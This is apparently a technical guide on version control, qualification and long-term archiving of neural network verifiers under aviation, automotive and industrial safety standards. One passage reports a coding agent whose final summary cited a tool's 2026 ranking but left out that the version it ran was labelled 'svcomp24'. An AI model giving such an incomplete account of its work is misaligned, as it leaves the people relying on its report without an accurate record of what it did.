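| DO-178B | Yes, and the verification tool needs TQL-5 | Keep the DO-178B process; after a change to the tool or its environment, analyse the impact, then reverify under that process or requalify under DO-330 |
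| DO-178B | Yes, and the verification tool needs TQL-4 | Requalify the tool under DO-330 |

The first row describes a company that is modifying the old software without upgrading the rest of its development process.

The rules for tools qualified under DO-178B before 2011 still matter as a precedent for how regulators treat an old qualification when a better standard arrives, even though today's neural network verifiers did not exist then. In most cases, the old qualification remains usable until something changes. *Impact of DO-178C on Software Tool Qualification* (Bhagat and Jingar, 2013) works through such a transition for an in-house tool that runs automated tests, and looks at how change impact analysis could carry an older qualification over to the new levels.

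The rules also limit when a company can add a verifier to an old programme, because a verifier is a formal method, meaning a technique that establishes properties by mathematical proof. A company modifying its software under the old edition may use formal methods only if the regulator has already accepted a process that includes them on an earlier certified project. If it has no such process, it must update all its processes, including tool qualification, to DO-178C and DO-330. Adding a verifier may therefore take far more work than qualifying the verifier alone.

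Each document describes an acceptable way to comply but is not binding in itself, so a company may propose another way. The FAA says that a company that chooses the FAA's method must follow it in all applicable respects.

### ISO 26262-8: checking that an old evaluation still applies

Under the 2018 edition of the automotive standard ISO 26262-8, a company considers whether a tool malfunction could introduce an error into the product or fail to detect one, and how likely somebody is to notice the malfunction. These two factors determine the tool confidence level. A verifier needs no qualification if other checks would almost certainly catch a false proof, but it gets the most demanding level, TCL3, if nothing else would catch it.

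The company must plan how it will use the tool, and the plan must identify the tool's version, configuration, use cases and operating environment. A verifier's configuration includes its settings file, which in NNV can determine whether a "holds" verdict is a proof.

ISO 26262-8 allows a project to rely on a tool evaluation or qualification that a supplier or another department has already done. The project must confirm that this earlier work is valid before using the tool, and must stay within the conditions of the evaluation. The standard gives the example of using the identical version and configuration for the same use cases, with the same measures against malfunctions.

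This example does not ban updates, but a company that changes versions loses the simplest justification for relying on the old evaluation. It has to argue that the evaluation still applies or repeat it.

One qualification method is tied even more closely to the version. A company can argue for confidence in a tool from its past successful use, but only for the version that was used. Teams that adopt a new verifier every year would build up little record of use. The standard recommends this method more strongly for the two lower automotive safety integrity levels, A and B. For C and D, it favors validating the tool or developing it to a safety standard. Research groups do not develop their verifiers to a safety standard.

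### IEC 61508-3: when old evidence counts for a new version

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508-3 has the most direct rule about versions. It covers offline support tools, such as verifiers, which people use during development and which do not run in the finished product. The company must qualify each new version of such a tool, but it may rely on evidence from an earlier version if it can show that any functional differences will not affect the tool's compatibility with the company's other tools, and that the new version is unlikely to contain significant new, unknown faults.

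The standard suggests three kinds of support for the claim about faults:

- a clear identification of the changes
- an analysis of the verification and validation that the new version has been through
- relevant experience from other users of the new version

A research verifier does well on the first of these because its repository records every edited line between two commits, which is more than many commercial vendors disclose. The other two are harder because the main public test of a new version, VNN-COMP, can miss false proofs, and that version may be replaced before other users have much experience with it.

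The nnenum team's changes for 2026 show how the rule could work. Reducing the memory the tool needs for convolution layers is a limited change, so a reviewer could read it, rerun the old test cases and argue that most of the earlier evidence still applies. That argument would fail for a move from NNV to n2v, which is a complete rewrite, because a company would have no sound reason to call new faults unlikely.

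### Machine-learning standards in December 2026

Aviation does not yet have a published standard for developing machine-learning systems. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has worked on one since 2019, under the names ARP6983 (SAE) and ED-324 (EUROCAE). In August 2025 the committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), gave June 2026 as the publication target. The first SAE ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. By June 2026 the target had moved to the end of the year, according to *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views of AI based* (ELISA, 2026), slides from a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems. In late October the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft with a target of December 31, 2026, and listed a supporting document for mid-2027.

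The first issue of the draft covers only networks that learn from labelled examples before deployment and do not change afterwards. This suits formal verification, because a proof about the network file still applies to the network in service. The draft also excludes functions with a development assurance level above C, so it would not cover a collision-avoidance function at level B.

If companies continue to choose qualification levels from DO-178C's table, a verifier for a network at level C or below needs only TQL-5, whatever credit they claim from its verdicts. According to the committee's slides, the draft leaves the existing standards in place and addresses only what is new about machine learning. Until the draft is published, DO-330 remains the source of rules on a verifier's version.

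EASA has proposed its own detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the European Union's AI Act. In September 2026 the agency was still moving towards requirements for specific areas of aviation (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). It has also consulted on a third issue of its AI concept paper, which extends its technical guidance to reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. A company cannot treat either proposal as a settled requirement for tool versions.

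EASA described its general approach to tools in a 2026 paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization. It wants a test for AI-based tools similar to the one in DO-178C. An organisation should qualify a tool to a level that matches the risk if it relies on the tool's output in a safety-related activity without fully and independently verifying that output.

Most neural network verifiers are not AI-based tools in this sense. They analyse neural networks with ordinary algorithms for computing linear bounds and splitting cases. Even vibecheck, which a coding agent wrote, is an ordinary program. The same distinction matters for ISO 22440, a draft standard on functional safety and AI. According to ELISA, its Appendix C covers the classification and qualification of AI tools. A company should check whether a rule covers tools that contain AI or tools that analyse it before applying the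 rule to a verifier.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. It works alongside ISO 26262, so a car maker must still meet the tool requirements of ISO 26262-8. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) provides a methodology for using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. It can help a company choose properties and methods, but the company must still justify its trust in a particular version of a verifier under the standard that governs the product.

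### Do the standards require companies to freeze their tools?

Safety standards provide for tool updates, although engineers often say that they require frozen tools. DO-178C describes how to derive a new baseline from an old one, DO-330 has guidance specifically for tools that have changed, and IEC 61508-3 sets conditions under which old evidence can support a new version.

To keep using an old edition of DO-178, a company must have maintained its original life cycle environment. This rule seems the closest to a freeze, but the FAA and EASA both include in that environment any improvements that the company has recorded in revised plans. A company can therefore replace a tool and keep using the old edition, as long as it has managed the replacement properly.

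The belief persists because freezing is usually the cheapest way to comply. To reuse an unchanged verifier under DO-330, a company confirms that the conditions hold and declares the tool in the new project's plan. To adopt a new commit, even at TQL-5, it has to do much more:

1. identify the new commit, libraries and settings, and put them in a new baseline
2. analyse what has changed and what the changes can affect
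3. revise the operational requirements if the verifier now behaves differently
4. repeat the affected tests in the operational environment
5. analyse the known problems of the new version
6. update the records and agree on the result with the authority

A tool qualification applies to a particular system, so a company with five aircraft programmes may have to get the same tool change approved five times. It can package the technical evidence for the programmes to share, but each one still needs its own approval.

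Other rules also give companies a reason to keep their tools unchanged. A company may keep using DO-178B for entirely new software only if, among other conditions, it has made no significant changes to its development environment. In the car industry, an argument based on a tool's successful use applies only to the version that was used. DO-330 lets a company use a tool's service history to support a move from TQL-5 to TQL-4, and that history is more persuasive if the tool did not change while the company collected it.

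These costs explain why a programme manager might refuse every update, but the standard does not require that refusal. If an assessor finds a serious defect in the frozen version, the manager cannot justify keeping it by saying that the standard forbids changing the tool, because the standard describes how to do so.

Freezing the verifier doesn't end the company's obligations either. If a graphics processor fails and that model is no longer sold, replacing it with a different model changes the operational environment, and the company must analyse the impact even though the verifier is the same. The company also has to keep the archive readable for as long as the product is in service, which is one reason industrial suppliers sell long-term support.

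DO-330 also lets a company use a qualified tool to check the output of an unqualified one. If the verifier writes proof certificates, the company could qualify the much simpler program that checks them, keep that checker unchanged for decades, and use whichever version of the verifier finds the most proofs. If a bug in the verifier produced an invalid proof, the checker would reject its certificate.

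Pothon describes the conditions for such an arrangement. The qualified tool must cover all the verification objectives that apply to the other tool's output, and the company must operate it under suitable conditions. The unqualified tool must not be able to interfere with it. A single error must not affect both tools, which the company can prevent by using separate teams, separate development processes or different technical approaches. Shared libraries are a particular concern. If the verifier and the checker both used PyTorch for arithmetic, the same rounding error could produce a false proof and cause the checker to accept it. A checker that uses exact arithmetic would avoid this problem, and its slower speed matters less because the checker does not have to search for the proof.

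This approach works only for "holds" verdicts that come with a certificate, and it depends on the certificate format staying the same. Where it applies, the company can qualify a small program that rarely needs to change instead of a large one that changes every summer.

The table sets out what each standard requires, including the two aviation projects that are not yet in force.

| Standard | Trigger | Required action |
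|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | A company uses a tool to develop, build or verify airborne software | Identify the tool, control changes to it and keep it retrievable throughout the product's service life |
| DO-330 | A new project reuses the same version in the same environment | Confirm that requirements, data and environments are unchanged and that the required level is no higher; declare the tool in the new project's plan |
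| DO-330 | The operational environment changes | Analyse the impact; show that the test environment is still representative; review the user's own verification and validation |
| DO-330 | The tool changes | Analyse the impact and carry out the re-verification it identifies |
| FAA AC 20-115D and EASA AMC 20-115D | A verification tool qualified under DO-178B changes, or its environment does, and TQL-5 is enough | Analyse the impact, then reverify under the DO-178B process or requalify under DO-330 |
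| FAA AC 20-115D and EASA AMC 20-115D | A company wants to declare DO-178B software equivalent to DO-178C, and its verification tool needs TQL-4 | Requalify the tool under DO-330 |
| ISO 26262-8 | A company plans to use a tool | Record its version, configuration, use cases and environment |
| ISO 26262-8 | A project relies on an earlier evaluation or qualification | Confirm before use that it is still valid, and stay within its conditions |
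| IEC 61508-3 | A company adopts a new version of an offline support tool | Qualify it; use earlier evidence only if the new version is compatible and unlikely to contain significant new faults |
| SAE ARP6983/EUROCAE ED-324 | Still a draft in late October 2026 | None yet; use DO-178C and DO-330 |
| EASA's AI trustworthiness proposal | Still a proposal in September 2026 | None yet; use DO-178C and DO-330 |

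## Fixing a verifier's configuration and keeping it usable for decades

An accident investigator may ask a company to repeat a proof that it used for certification 25 years earlier. The company will need the verifier's source code, every other item that can affect the verdict, a record of how those items fit together, and a computer that still runs them. A careful engineer can record the configuration at the start of a project, but keeping it working is harder, mainly because most of the leading verifiers depend on graphics processors, which go out of date quickly.

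### What belongs in the baseline

Each of these configuration items can change a verdict, though not all of them can cause a false proof:

| Configuration item | How it can change a verdict |
|---|---|
| Verifier commit, and the commit of each submodule | This code computes the bounds and keeps track of the cases, so a bug in it can cause a false proof |
| Settings file | It selects the bounding method, the splitting rule and the search for counterexamples |
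| Time limit | A shorter limit turns slow proofs into "inconclusive" |
| Random seed | The search for counterexamples starts from random points, and some starting points miss a violation |
| Network file and converter | A different converter can produce a different network |
| Property file and parser | A misread property leads to a valid proof of the wrong statement |
| Python | It limits which versions of the libraries will install |
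| PyTorch, CUDA and driver | They do the arithmetic, and different rounding shifts the bounds |
| Solver and its licence | The verifier can't settle some questions without the solver |
| Processor or GPU model | It affects both the speed and the rounding |

A submodule is a separate repository that a project includes at one particular commit. α,β-CROWN uses auto_LiRPA as a submodule to compute the bounds, so a record that gives only α,β-CROWN's own commit may leave out auto_LiRPA.

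A tool's name can't replace a commit, even with a label attached. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) lists the competition copy of α,β-CROWN beside a repository labeled "latest version". That label is unsuitable for a baseline because it refers to different code every time the team makes a change.

### A manifest for α,β-CROWN

A manifest is a file that lists the exact contents of a baseline. The example below is for property 3 on one ACAS Xu network. Its commit and library version come from ADA Research's *abCROWN*, the documentation of a research library that calls the verifier. The minimum versions of Python and PyTorch come from auto_LiRPA's *Installation*. The hardware is the GPU machine on which ten of the thirteen tools ran in VNN-COMP 2026.

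| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Verifier | α,β-CROWN, commit 6b8bbcfac1c01da1cabd240a87e4dce1a65f5a2b |
| Bounding library | auto_LiRPA 0.7.0, with its own commit hash |
| Python | The exact version installed (3.11 is the minimum) |
| PyTorch | The exact version and build installed (2.0 is the minimum) |
| CUDA, driver and operating system | The exact versions, read from the machine |
| Settings | The file's hash, plus a printout of every value the program used, including defaults |
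| Arithmetic | 32-bit or 64-bit floating point |
| Time limit | 116 seconds |
| Random seed | One fixed number |
| Network | The ONNX file's hash, and the name and version of the program that exported it |
| Property | The file's hash, its VNN-LIB version and the units of its inputs |
| Solver | Gurobi's version and licence terms, or "not used" |
| Hardware | NVIDIA A10G GPU with 24 GB of memory; 32 virtual processors; 128 GB of RAM |
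| Expected result | "Holds", with the running time and the full log |

The entries for Python and PyTorch have to give exact version numbers, because a range such as "Python 3.11 or later", though useful for installing the software today, includes versions that don't exist yet.

The printout of settings guards against an unnoticed mismatch between the archived settings file and the settings the verifier used. MathWorks bases its ACAS Xu example on a 17-option settings file that the α,β-CROWN team wrote for the 2023 competition, and identifies it by commit 1a3533a. ADA Research notes that commit 6b8bbcf goes with a newer layout for the default settings. If an engineer combined the old file with the new commit, the program might report an error, which would reveal the mismatch. If it instead used a default for an option that had been moved or renamed, the run would look normal, but the archived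 file would not describe it.

A company can make the baseline in six steps:

1. Download the source code at the chosen commits, with all the libraries and installers, and record a hash for each file.
2. Build the verifier on a computer with no internet connection. If the build fails, something is missing from the archive.
3. Run a set of reference questions several times, including some that come close to the time limit.
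4. Store the verdicts, counterexamples, running times and logs.
5. Give the archive and the manifest to an engineer who did not prepare them, and ask that person to rebuild the verifier and get the same verdicts.
6. Approve the result as the baseline, and make any later change through the controlled process.

The fifth step is tedious, but it is the best way to find out what the first engineer forgot to write down. It is much easier to do while that engineer still works for the company.

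### Why the settings file is part of the tool

A verifier's settings can affect its results as much as a new release. König, van Rijn and Hoos built a portfolio of tuned configurations for the commercial type of solver used by two verifiers, MIPVerify and Venus, without developing a new proof method. This cut computing time by average factors of up to 4.7 for MIPVerify and 10.3 for Venus. At the larger factor, a question that takes one minute with tuned settings would take more than ten minutes without them. Under a 116-second limit, the tuned run would prove the property and the untuned run would be inconclusive.

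*Automated Machine Learning for Neural Network Verification*, a doctoral thesis from Leiden University, concludes that verifiers built on such solvers are sensitive to their settings. α,β-CROWN has enough settings that Kaulen and Hoos presented a paper at the 2026 Symposium on AI Verification about configuring it automatically. A company that uses a program to choose a verifier's settings should archive the chosen values. It needs to keep the program only if it expects to choose new settings later.

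The time limit needs the same care, although researchers can often set it less strictly. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, used α,β-CROWN to compare methods of training networks that are easier to verify. When they cut the limit from 1,000 seconds per question to 100 on one set of images, the total time for one method fell from 1,311 hours to 208, and the comparison came out the same. On a second set of images, they needed a limit of 250 seconds. They were comparing the percentage of questions that each network passed, so losing a few proofs made little difference. A certification argument may depend on every proof, so a 100-second limit could undermine it if one proof takes 101 seconds.

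Settings can also depend on how the network was prepared. MathWorks multiplies the outputs of the ACAS Xu networks by −1, which turns the lowest score into the highest. It therefore changes one of the 17 options, `loss_reduction_func`, from "max" to "min". Each value is right for its version of the network, but a reviewer who compared only the two settings files would probably report a mistake.

The inputs need conversion too. The competition's ACAS Xu networks do not read distances in feet. Their inputs are rescaled numbers, and MathWorks gives the conversion for distance as

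scaled distance = (distance in feet − 19,791.091) / 60,261

Property 3 covers distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet, which become −0.3035 to −0.2986 after rescaling. If an engineer paired the rescaled property with a network that expects feet, the verifier would check the network's behavior for an intruder about minus four inches away. It might well return "holds", and the proof would be valid but irrelevant to aircraft. A file hash can't reveal this mistake, because each file is correct on its own, so the manifest has to include the units.

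Other tools rewrite the network automatically. CAISAR, a platform that runs several verifiers from one specification, can now combine several networks into a new ONNX file and build part of the property into it, according to *CAISAR release 2.0, a platform for characterizing AI safety and robustness*. The verifier then checks the new file. A company that does this has to include the CAISAR version in its baseline and archive the generated file with the originals.

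### Arithmetic and hardware

Because of rounding, the order in which numbers are added can change their sum. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, because the format can't represent 16,777,217. Adding 1 again gives the same result. But if the program adds the two 1s first and then adds 2 to 16,777,216, it gets 16,777,218. PyTorch and CUDA determine the order in which the GPU adds long lists of numbers, and that order may differ on another GPU or in another release.

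They can also choose a different number format. Since 2020, many NVIDIA GPUs have been able to multiply matrices in a faster format called TF32, which keeps 10 binary digits of the fraction where ordinary 32-bit arithmetic keeps 23. PyTorch used TF32 for these multiplications by default in versions 1.7 to 1.11 and stopped in version 1.12. An older copy of the instructions for auto_LiRPA recommended PyTorch 1.11. A program can override the default in either version, so the manifest should record the format a run used as well as the PyTorch version.

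A machine's speed can also determine whether a verifier reaches a result before its time limit. LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, ran auto_LiRPA on 200 questions about image-recognition networks, with 300 seconds for each. It finished 100 of them on a server with 40 processor cores and no GPU, and all 200 on a server with an NVIDIA A100 GPU. The network, the property and the library were the same, so half of the questions would have been inconclusive on the server without a GPU only because time ran out.

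A program may switch processors without anyone asking it to. The MathWorks example uses a GPU if it finds one and otherwise runs on the CPU. If a company archives such a program, a broken GPU could later change the configuration without producing an error. The log should therefore record which device ran the computation, and the rerun should stop if that device is not the one in the manifest.

### What a container leaves out

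A container packages a program with its libraries and most of the operating system's files, so engineers can copy it to another computer and start it without reinstalling everything. A container for a verifier can hold the verifier's code, Python, PyTorch and the CUDA libraries, all in the right versions. CAISAR's developers distribute their platform this way and also supply a recipe for Nix, a system that builds software from precisely identified inputs.

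A container uses the operating system kernel, GPU driver and GPU of the computer it runs on. An engineer who restores a container from 2026 on a machine from 2036 gets the original libraries, but they run on a different kernel, driver and GPU. As a result, the rounding may be different, or the program may not start at all.

Building containers can cause trouble too, because many build scripts download components from the internet. The build script for LeCates and Wu's program Luna downloads four libraries if they aren't already on the computer. The installer for a verification package from ADA Research picks different files depending on whether the computer has a GPU, so two engineers who run the same command can end up with different software. VNN-COMP requires each team to supply a script that installs its tool, including any licences, without human help. A company could start from that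 script, but it should replace every download with a file from its own archive.

The archive needs both source code and executables. Someone who wants to repeat an old result exactly should use the original executable, because a new compiler may arrange the arithmetic differently. Someone who has to fix a bug or move the verifier to another machine needs the source code and the original compiler.

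PyRAT's customers can archive only the finished program unless they negotiate for more. The 2026 competition report lists a repository and a commit for Agate, but adds that the full source is available on request. A company should request it before relying on the tool.

### Licences that expire

A licence can stop a preserved verifier from running, because commercial programs often check for a valid licence when they start. The licence may expire on a fixed date, apply to one particular computer, or require a connection to a server that the vendor later shuts down. Copying the program into a container doesn't extend or transfer the licence.

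An overview of a verifier may not list every licence it needs. The overview in the VNN-COMP 2026 report lists no external licence for vibecheck or Bright, but the teams' own descriptions of both tools mention Gurobi. α,β-CROWN needs Gurobi only for certain benchmarks. A company can check whether its own questions need Gurobi by running its reference set without it.

If the verifier needs a commercial solver, the company should buy a licence that has no end date, works without a connection to the vendor, and can be moved to a replacement computer. It should also archive the solver's installer, since vendors do not offer old releases forever. The company could instead choose a verifier with fewer commercial parts. n2v is fully open source and uses HiGHS, a free solver. SuperSimple, which is much more basic, also needs no commercial licence.

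MATLAB-based tools are harder to keep usable because they depend on licences. CORA and NNV need a MATLAB licence, and running α,β-CROWN on a GPU from MATLAB also requires a licence for MathWorks' Parallel Computing Toolbox.

### How a frozen stack decays

Software files do not wear out, so a frozen verifier could in principle run on its original computer for as long as someone sells replacements for the parts that fail.

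New GPU designs appear often. Willemsen, van Stein and van Werkhoven (2026), in *Automated Algorithm Design For Auto-Tuning Optimizers*, put the average lifetime of a GPU architecture at 1.96 years. At that rate, an aircraft with a service life of 20 to 30 years would outlast ten to fifteen of them. NVIDIA supports each design for longer than that, but not for nearly as long as an aircraft flies:

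| GPU generation | Introduced | Dropped from CUDA |
|---|---|---|
| Fermi | 2010 | CUDA 9, in 2017 |
| Kepler | 2012 | CUDA 12, in 2022 |
| Maxwell | 2014 | CUDA 13, in 2025 |
| Pascal | 2016 | CUDA 13, in 2025 |
| Volta | 2017 | CUDA 13, in 2025 |

These generations received 7 to 11 years of support. In 2026, VNN-COMP still offered teams a machine with a V100, a Volta chip, but none chose it.

A company with a frozen configuration doesn't have to install CUDA 13, so losing support for an old GPU does no immediate harm. A worse problem is that old software may not work on a new GPU. PyTorch 1.8, which Wang and colleagues used, came out in March 2021, a year before NVIDIA announced its Hopper GPUs, so its prebuilt files contain no machine code for them. Python's developers stopped supporting version 3.7, the oldest that Wang and colleagues allow, in June 2023.

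Suppose a company froze that configuration in 2021 and its last GPU fails in 2035. A new GPU will need a newer driver and almost certainly a newer version of CUDA, which will need a newer PyTorch. That PyTorch will need a newer Python, and the verifier code from 2021 may not run with either of them. The company then has to change nearly every item in its baseline to replace one broken part. A driver can sometimes translate old GPU code for a new chip, which saves the company from reinstalling everything, but the translated code is new and nobody tested it during the original qualification.

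The obvious precaution is to buy several identical computers at the start and store some of them. In storage, batteries run down and solid-state drives can lose data if they go without power for years, so somebody has to switch the machines on periodically and copy the archive to fresh media. The old operating system will no longer receive security updates, which is a good reason to keep these machines off the network.

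A company with small networks can do better by qualifying a second configuration that doesn't use a GPU. Ordinary processors have changed less abruptly than GPUs, and today's PCs can still run much of the PC software from decades ago. LeCates and Wu's measurements suggest that the loss of speed would be tolerable for ACAS Xu. Without a GPU, auto_LiRPA computed its bounds for all 184 ACAS Xu questions in about six seconds each on average. Those runs did not split the questions into cases, so full proofs would take longer. For the image networks, where half of the runs timed out, a configuration without a GPU would need much longer time limits.

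If the company runs both configurations at the start and they agree, it will have a tested fallback when the last GPU fails. Building one after that would be much harder, because there would be no working original to compare it with.

### Checking the archive every year

Archives tend to fail without anyone noticing, so a company should regularly rebuild its verifier from the archive and rerun the reference questions. Once a year is reasonable, and someone other than the last person to do it should do the work.

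The reference set should include properties that hold, properties that are violated, conditions with "or", and several queries that finish just inside the time limit. The last group gives the earliest warning because running times usually drift before any verdict changes. If a query that used to take 90 seconds now takes 110, the company still has time to find out why.

When a verdict does change, the kind of change indicates how urgent it is:

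| Original verdict | New verdict | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Holds | Inconclusive | Repeat with a longer time limit; if the property then holds, look for a cause in the hardware or settings |
| Violated | Inconclusive | Run the stored counterexample through the network; if it still breaks the property, the original verdict stands |
| Inconclusive | Holds or violated | Find out which item changed, because a faithful rebuild should not do better either |
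| Holds | Violated | Check the counterexample; if it is valid, open a problem report and treat the old proof as false until someone explains it |
| Violated | Holds | Run the stored counterexample; if it is valid, the new verdict is a false proof |

A company could automate these checks with VNN-COMP's competition software, which can start each tool with a network, a property and a time limit.

The company can also store enough of each proof to check it without the original verifier. LeanDojo's *CROWNNodeCertAlphaBeta* documents a checker for this purpose, written in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. For each step in the network, the company would store the range of possible values, the straight-line bounds and the slopes α that the verifier chose. An optional entry for each ReLU records whether the verifier assumed it was inactive (−1), active (1) or neither (0). The checker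 then recalculates the bounds and accepts the stored ones if they match.

This removes the need for a GPU, because recalculating a bound with known slopes is far easier than searching for good ones. The check is not exact, because the bounds have to match only within a small rounding tolerance. Each file also covers only one combination of ReLU assumptions, so if the verifier split a question into a thousand cases, the company would need a thousand files and a separate check that the cases cover every possibility. The company must save these files during the original run, because a later reader can't recover them from a log that contains only "holds".

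### Precedents from compilers and software verification

Avionics companies already depend on compilers, which are also complicated tools, for decades. AdaCore, which sells compilers for the Ada programming language, offers what it calls a sustained branch. The customer chooses one release, and AdaCore maintains a separate line of that release for as long as the customer pays. AdaCore corrects serious defects in the branch but leaves out new features added to its main product, so the customer can get a correction without having to accept and analyse several years of unrelated changes.

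A neural network verifier would benefit from the same treatment. The fix for the "or" bug changed one rule about when the verifier may report "holds". On a sustained branch, that rule would be the only change to review. In a research repository, a company that wants the fix may have to take a new clipping method, a new parser and a newer PyTorch with it, or find someone who can port the fix to the old code.

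The organisers of SV-COMP, the annual competition for verifiers of ordinary software, have worked on a different part of the problem. SV-COMP is older than VNN-COMP, and it ran for the 15th time in 2026, according to *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (2026). It uses a public catalogue called FM-Tools. *FM Meets AI*, by Beyer, Lemberger and Wachowitz, describes the catalogue as covering more than 60 verifiers and 20 test generators.

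Each tool in the catalogue has a structured data file. The file for the verifier CPAchecker lists its two maintainers, 4.2.2 as the latest version, and a ready-made container based on Ubuntu 24.04. The container's address includes a DOI, a permanent identifier, from the research archive Zenodo. A companion program, fm-weck, can fetch a tool by name and version and run it in its container.

Beyer and colleagues demonstrate this with a coding agent that has to check a C program for memory errors. The agent looked up the SV-COMP 2026 results, picked the top tool in the relevant category, PredatorHP, and found that the newest available version was labeled "svcomp24". That version ran without manual setup and returned a verdict. In its final summary, the agent mentioned PredatorHP's first place in 2026 but left out the 2024 label. A company that used such a summary as safety evidence would have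 no record of which version produced the verdict.

VNN-COMP could adopt most of this system fairly easily, since its teams already submit installation scripts, but it lacks a permanent copy of each tool's code. Depositing each year's entries in an archive such as Zenodo would keep them from disappearing, though it would not provide anyone to correct them. Archiving would also help VNN-COMP less than it helps SV-COMP, whose tools run on ordinary processors and so depend less on anything outside the container.

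### Who could maintain a research verifier

The team that wrote the verifier knows it best but has little reason to spend time on a ten-year-old version, because correcting old releases doesn't earn anyone a doctorate. A company could pay the team's university to do the work, but the company would then depend on a group whose members change almost every year.

The company could also take over the code and keep a sustained branch for its own use. It would copy the repository, assign at least two engineers to learn the parts that the proofs depend on, follow the original project's problem reports, and apply only the corrections that matter. This would suit a large manufacturer with several programmes that use the same verifier, but it would be expensive for a supplier with one small network. Several manufacturers could share the cost, since they don't compete on the quality of their bound propagation.

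MathWorks looks like the most natural commercial candidate because it already sells engineering software to aerospace companies and offers a package for running α,β-CROWN. But it describes the package as an interface to the implementation that the α,β-CROWN team develops. Its ACAS Xu example cites the team's repository with a date of September 3, 2025, but doesn't give the commit inside the package or a support period. Before relying on the package, a company should ask MathWorks to state in writing which commit each release contains, and whether it will correct a false proof in an old release or only in the newest one. Without those answers, having a supplier to contact would give the company little more certainty about its baseline.

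LeCates and Wu, both at Amherst College, wrote Luna in C++ because existing implementations of α-CROWN, the version of bound propagation with adjustable slopes, were available only in Python, which makes them awkward to build into long-lived products. Luna has about 20,000 lines of code, a stable interface that other programs can call, and more than 45 test files. Some of the tests check a general rule, such as that the more advanced bounds must never be looser than the crudest ones. A company could run the same tests at every annual check.

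LeCates and Wu compared Luna with auto_LiRPA on 11 sets of competition questions. Without a GPU, Luna's bounds were tighter on five sets, equal on four and very slightly looser on two, and it was faster on all eleven. On ACAS Xu, the average width of the output range was 867 for Luna and 883 for auto_LiRPA, even though both programs implement α-CROWN. LeCates and Wu attribute much of the difference to decisions that the published algorithm leaves open, such as whether an intermediate bound may get looser while the program adjusts the slopes, which Luna does not allow. So a company can't replace one program with the other and keep its old evidence, and the same is true of NNV and n2v.

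Removing Python leaves fewer dependencies that can decay, but Luna still needs libtorch, the C++ form of PyTorch, and the libraries that read ONNX files. Its GPU support therefore ages in the same way as α,β-CROWN's. Sharing PyTorch's underlying library with α,β-CROWN also makes Luna a weaker cross-check than it appears. LeCates and Wu acknowledge that Luna's guarantees, like those of other leading tools, hold only if floating-point rounding is ignored.

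The larger gap is that Luna only computes bounds and does not split a question into cases. It supported 11 of the 16 benchmark sets in the main track of VNN-COMP 2025. To use it for the harder ACAS Xu questions, someone would have to write a branch-and-bound program around it, qualify that program, and maintain both.

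## Deciding whether to stay with a fixed version or update it

A company that has fixed its verifier's version can usually leave it alone until one of four things happens. Somebody reports a soundness defect in it, the company retrains its network into a form the verifier can't handle, a part or licence becomes unobtainable, or a newer verifier settles questions that the old one left inconclusive. The company then has four options:

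- stay with the old version and restrict what engineers may use it for
- backport a fix, which means copying one correction from the new version into the old one
- adopt the new release
- keep the old version and run the new one beside it

A soundness defect needs the most work because it casts doubt on evidence the company has already submitted. The other three events mainly affect what the company can do next.

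### Soundness defects in released verifiers

False proofs are hard to find because when a question is difficult enough to expose one, often nobody can find the counterexample. *SoundnessBench* avoids this problem by training networks that each contain counterexamples chosen in advance. Each network is trained to give a wrong answer at every planted input and right answers at the other inputs that an attack program tries. The researchers then attacked the finished networks much harder, with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and discarded every question for which the attack found a counterexample. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks, and a verifier that returns "holds" on any of those questions has produced a false proof.

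Three well-known verifiers gave false proofs:

| Verifier | False proofs | Type of network | Cause | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, 2024 competition version | 10 when splitting on neurons, 7 when splitting on inputs | Average pooling | Wrong assumption in auto_LiRPA | Released |
| NeuralSAT | 10 when splitting on neurons, 4 when splitting on inputs | Average pooling | Same | Released |
| Marabou, 2023 competition version | 29 | Tanh networks and vision transformers | Unknown | None for a known cause |
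| Marabou, 2024 competition version | 0 | | | |
| PyRAT, 2024 competition version | 0 | | | |

PyRAT's clean result is partly due to how often it returns "inconclusive", which gives it fewer chances to be wrong. On one group of image networks, it proved 25 percent of the ordinary questions, while α,β-CROWN proved 45 percent when splitting on neurons.

Average pooling shrinks an image by replacing each small window of values with its average. The kernel size is the width of the window, and the stride is how far the window moves each time. auto_LiRPA treated the two as equal, so that windows never overlapped, and gave no warning when they differed.

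A simplified example shows how such an assumption can produce a false proof. Take five values, each between −1 and 1, and average them in windows of three with a stride of two. The first window covers values 1 to 3 and the second 3 to 5, so the sum of the two averages is (x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄ + x₅)/3, which can reach 2. A program built on the assumption that windows don't overlap might count x₃ only once, calculate a maximum of 5/3, and falsely report a proof that the sum always stays below 1.8.

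The defect did not always produce false proofs. On ten other questions with the same architecture but three input channels instead of one, neither α,β-CROWN nor NeuralSAT gave a false proof. The number of false proofs also depended on the splitting rule, although the rule is only a heuristic. On one group of nine questions, NeuralSAT gave nine false proofs with one rule and three with the other. A company therefore can't conclude from a clean test run that its frozen version is free of a reported bug, and somebody has to read the code to find out.

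The researchers sent their test cases to auto_LiRPA's developers, who fixed the library, and both verifiers adopted the fix. The 2022 release of auto_LiRPA on PyPI predates the fix.

The α,β-CROWN team also proposed a version of the benchmark for VNN-COMP. Kaulen and colleagues state that every question in it had a counterexample in 2025. A team could therefore protect its score by configuring its tool never to return "holds" on that benchmark. The original benchmark includes ordinary questions to prevent this, so a company should run the original, with the settings it uses for its own networks.

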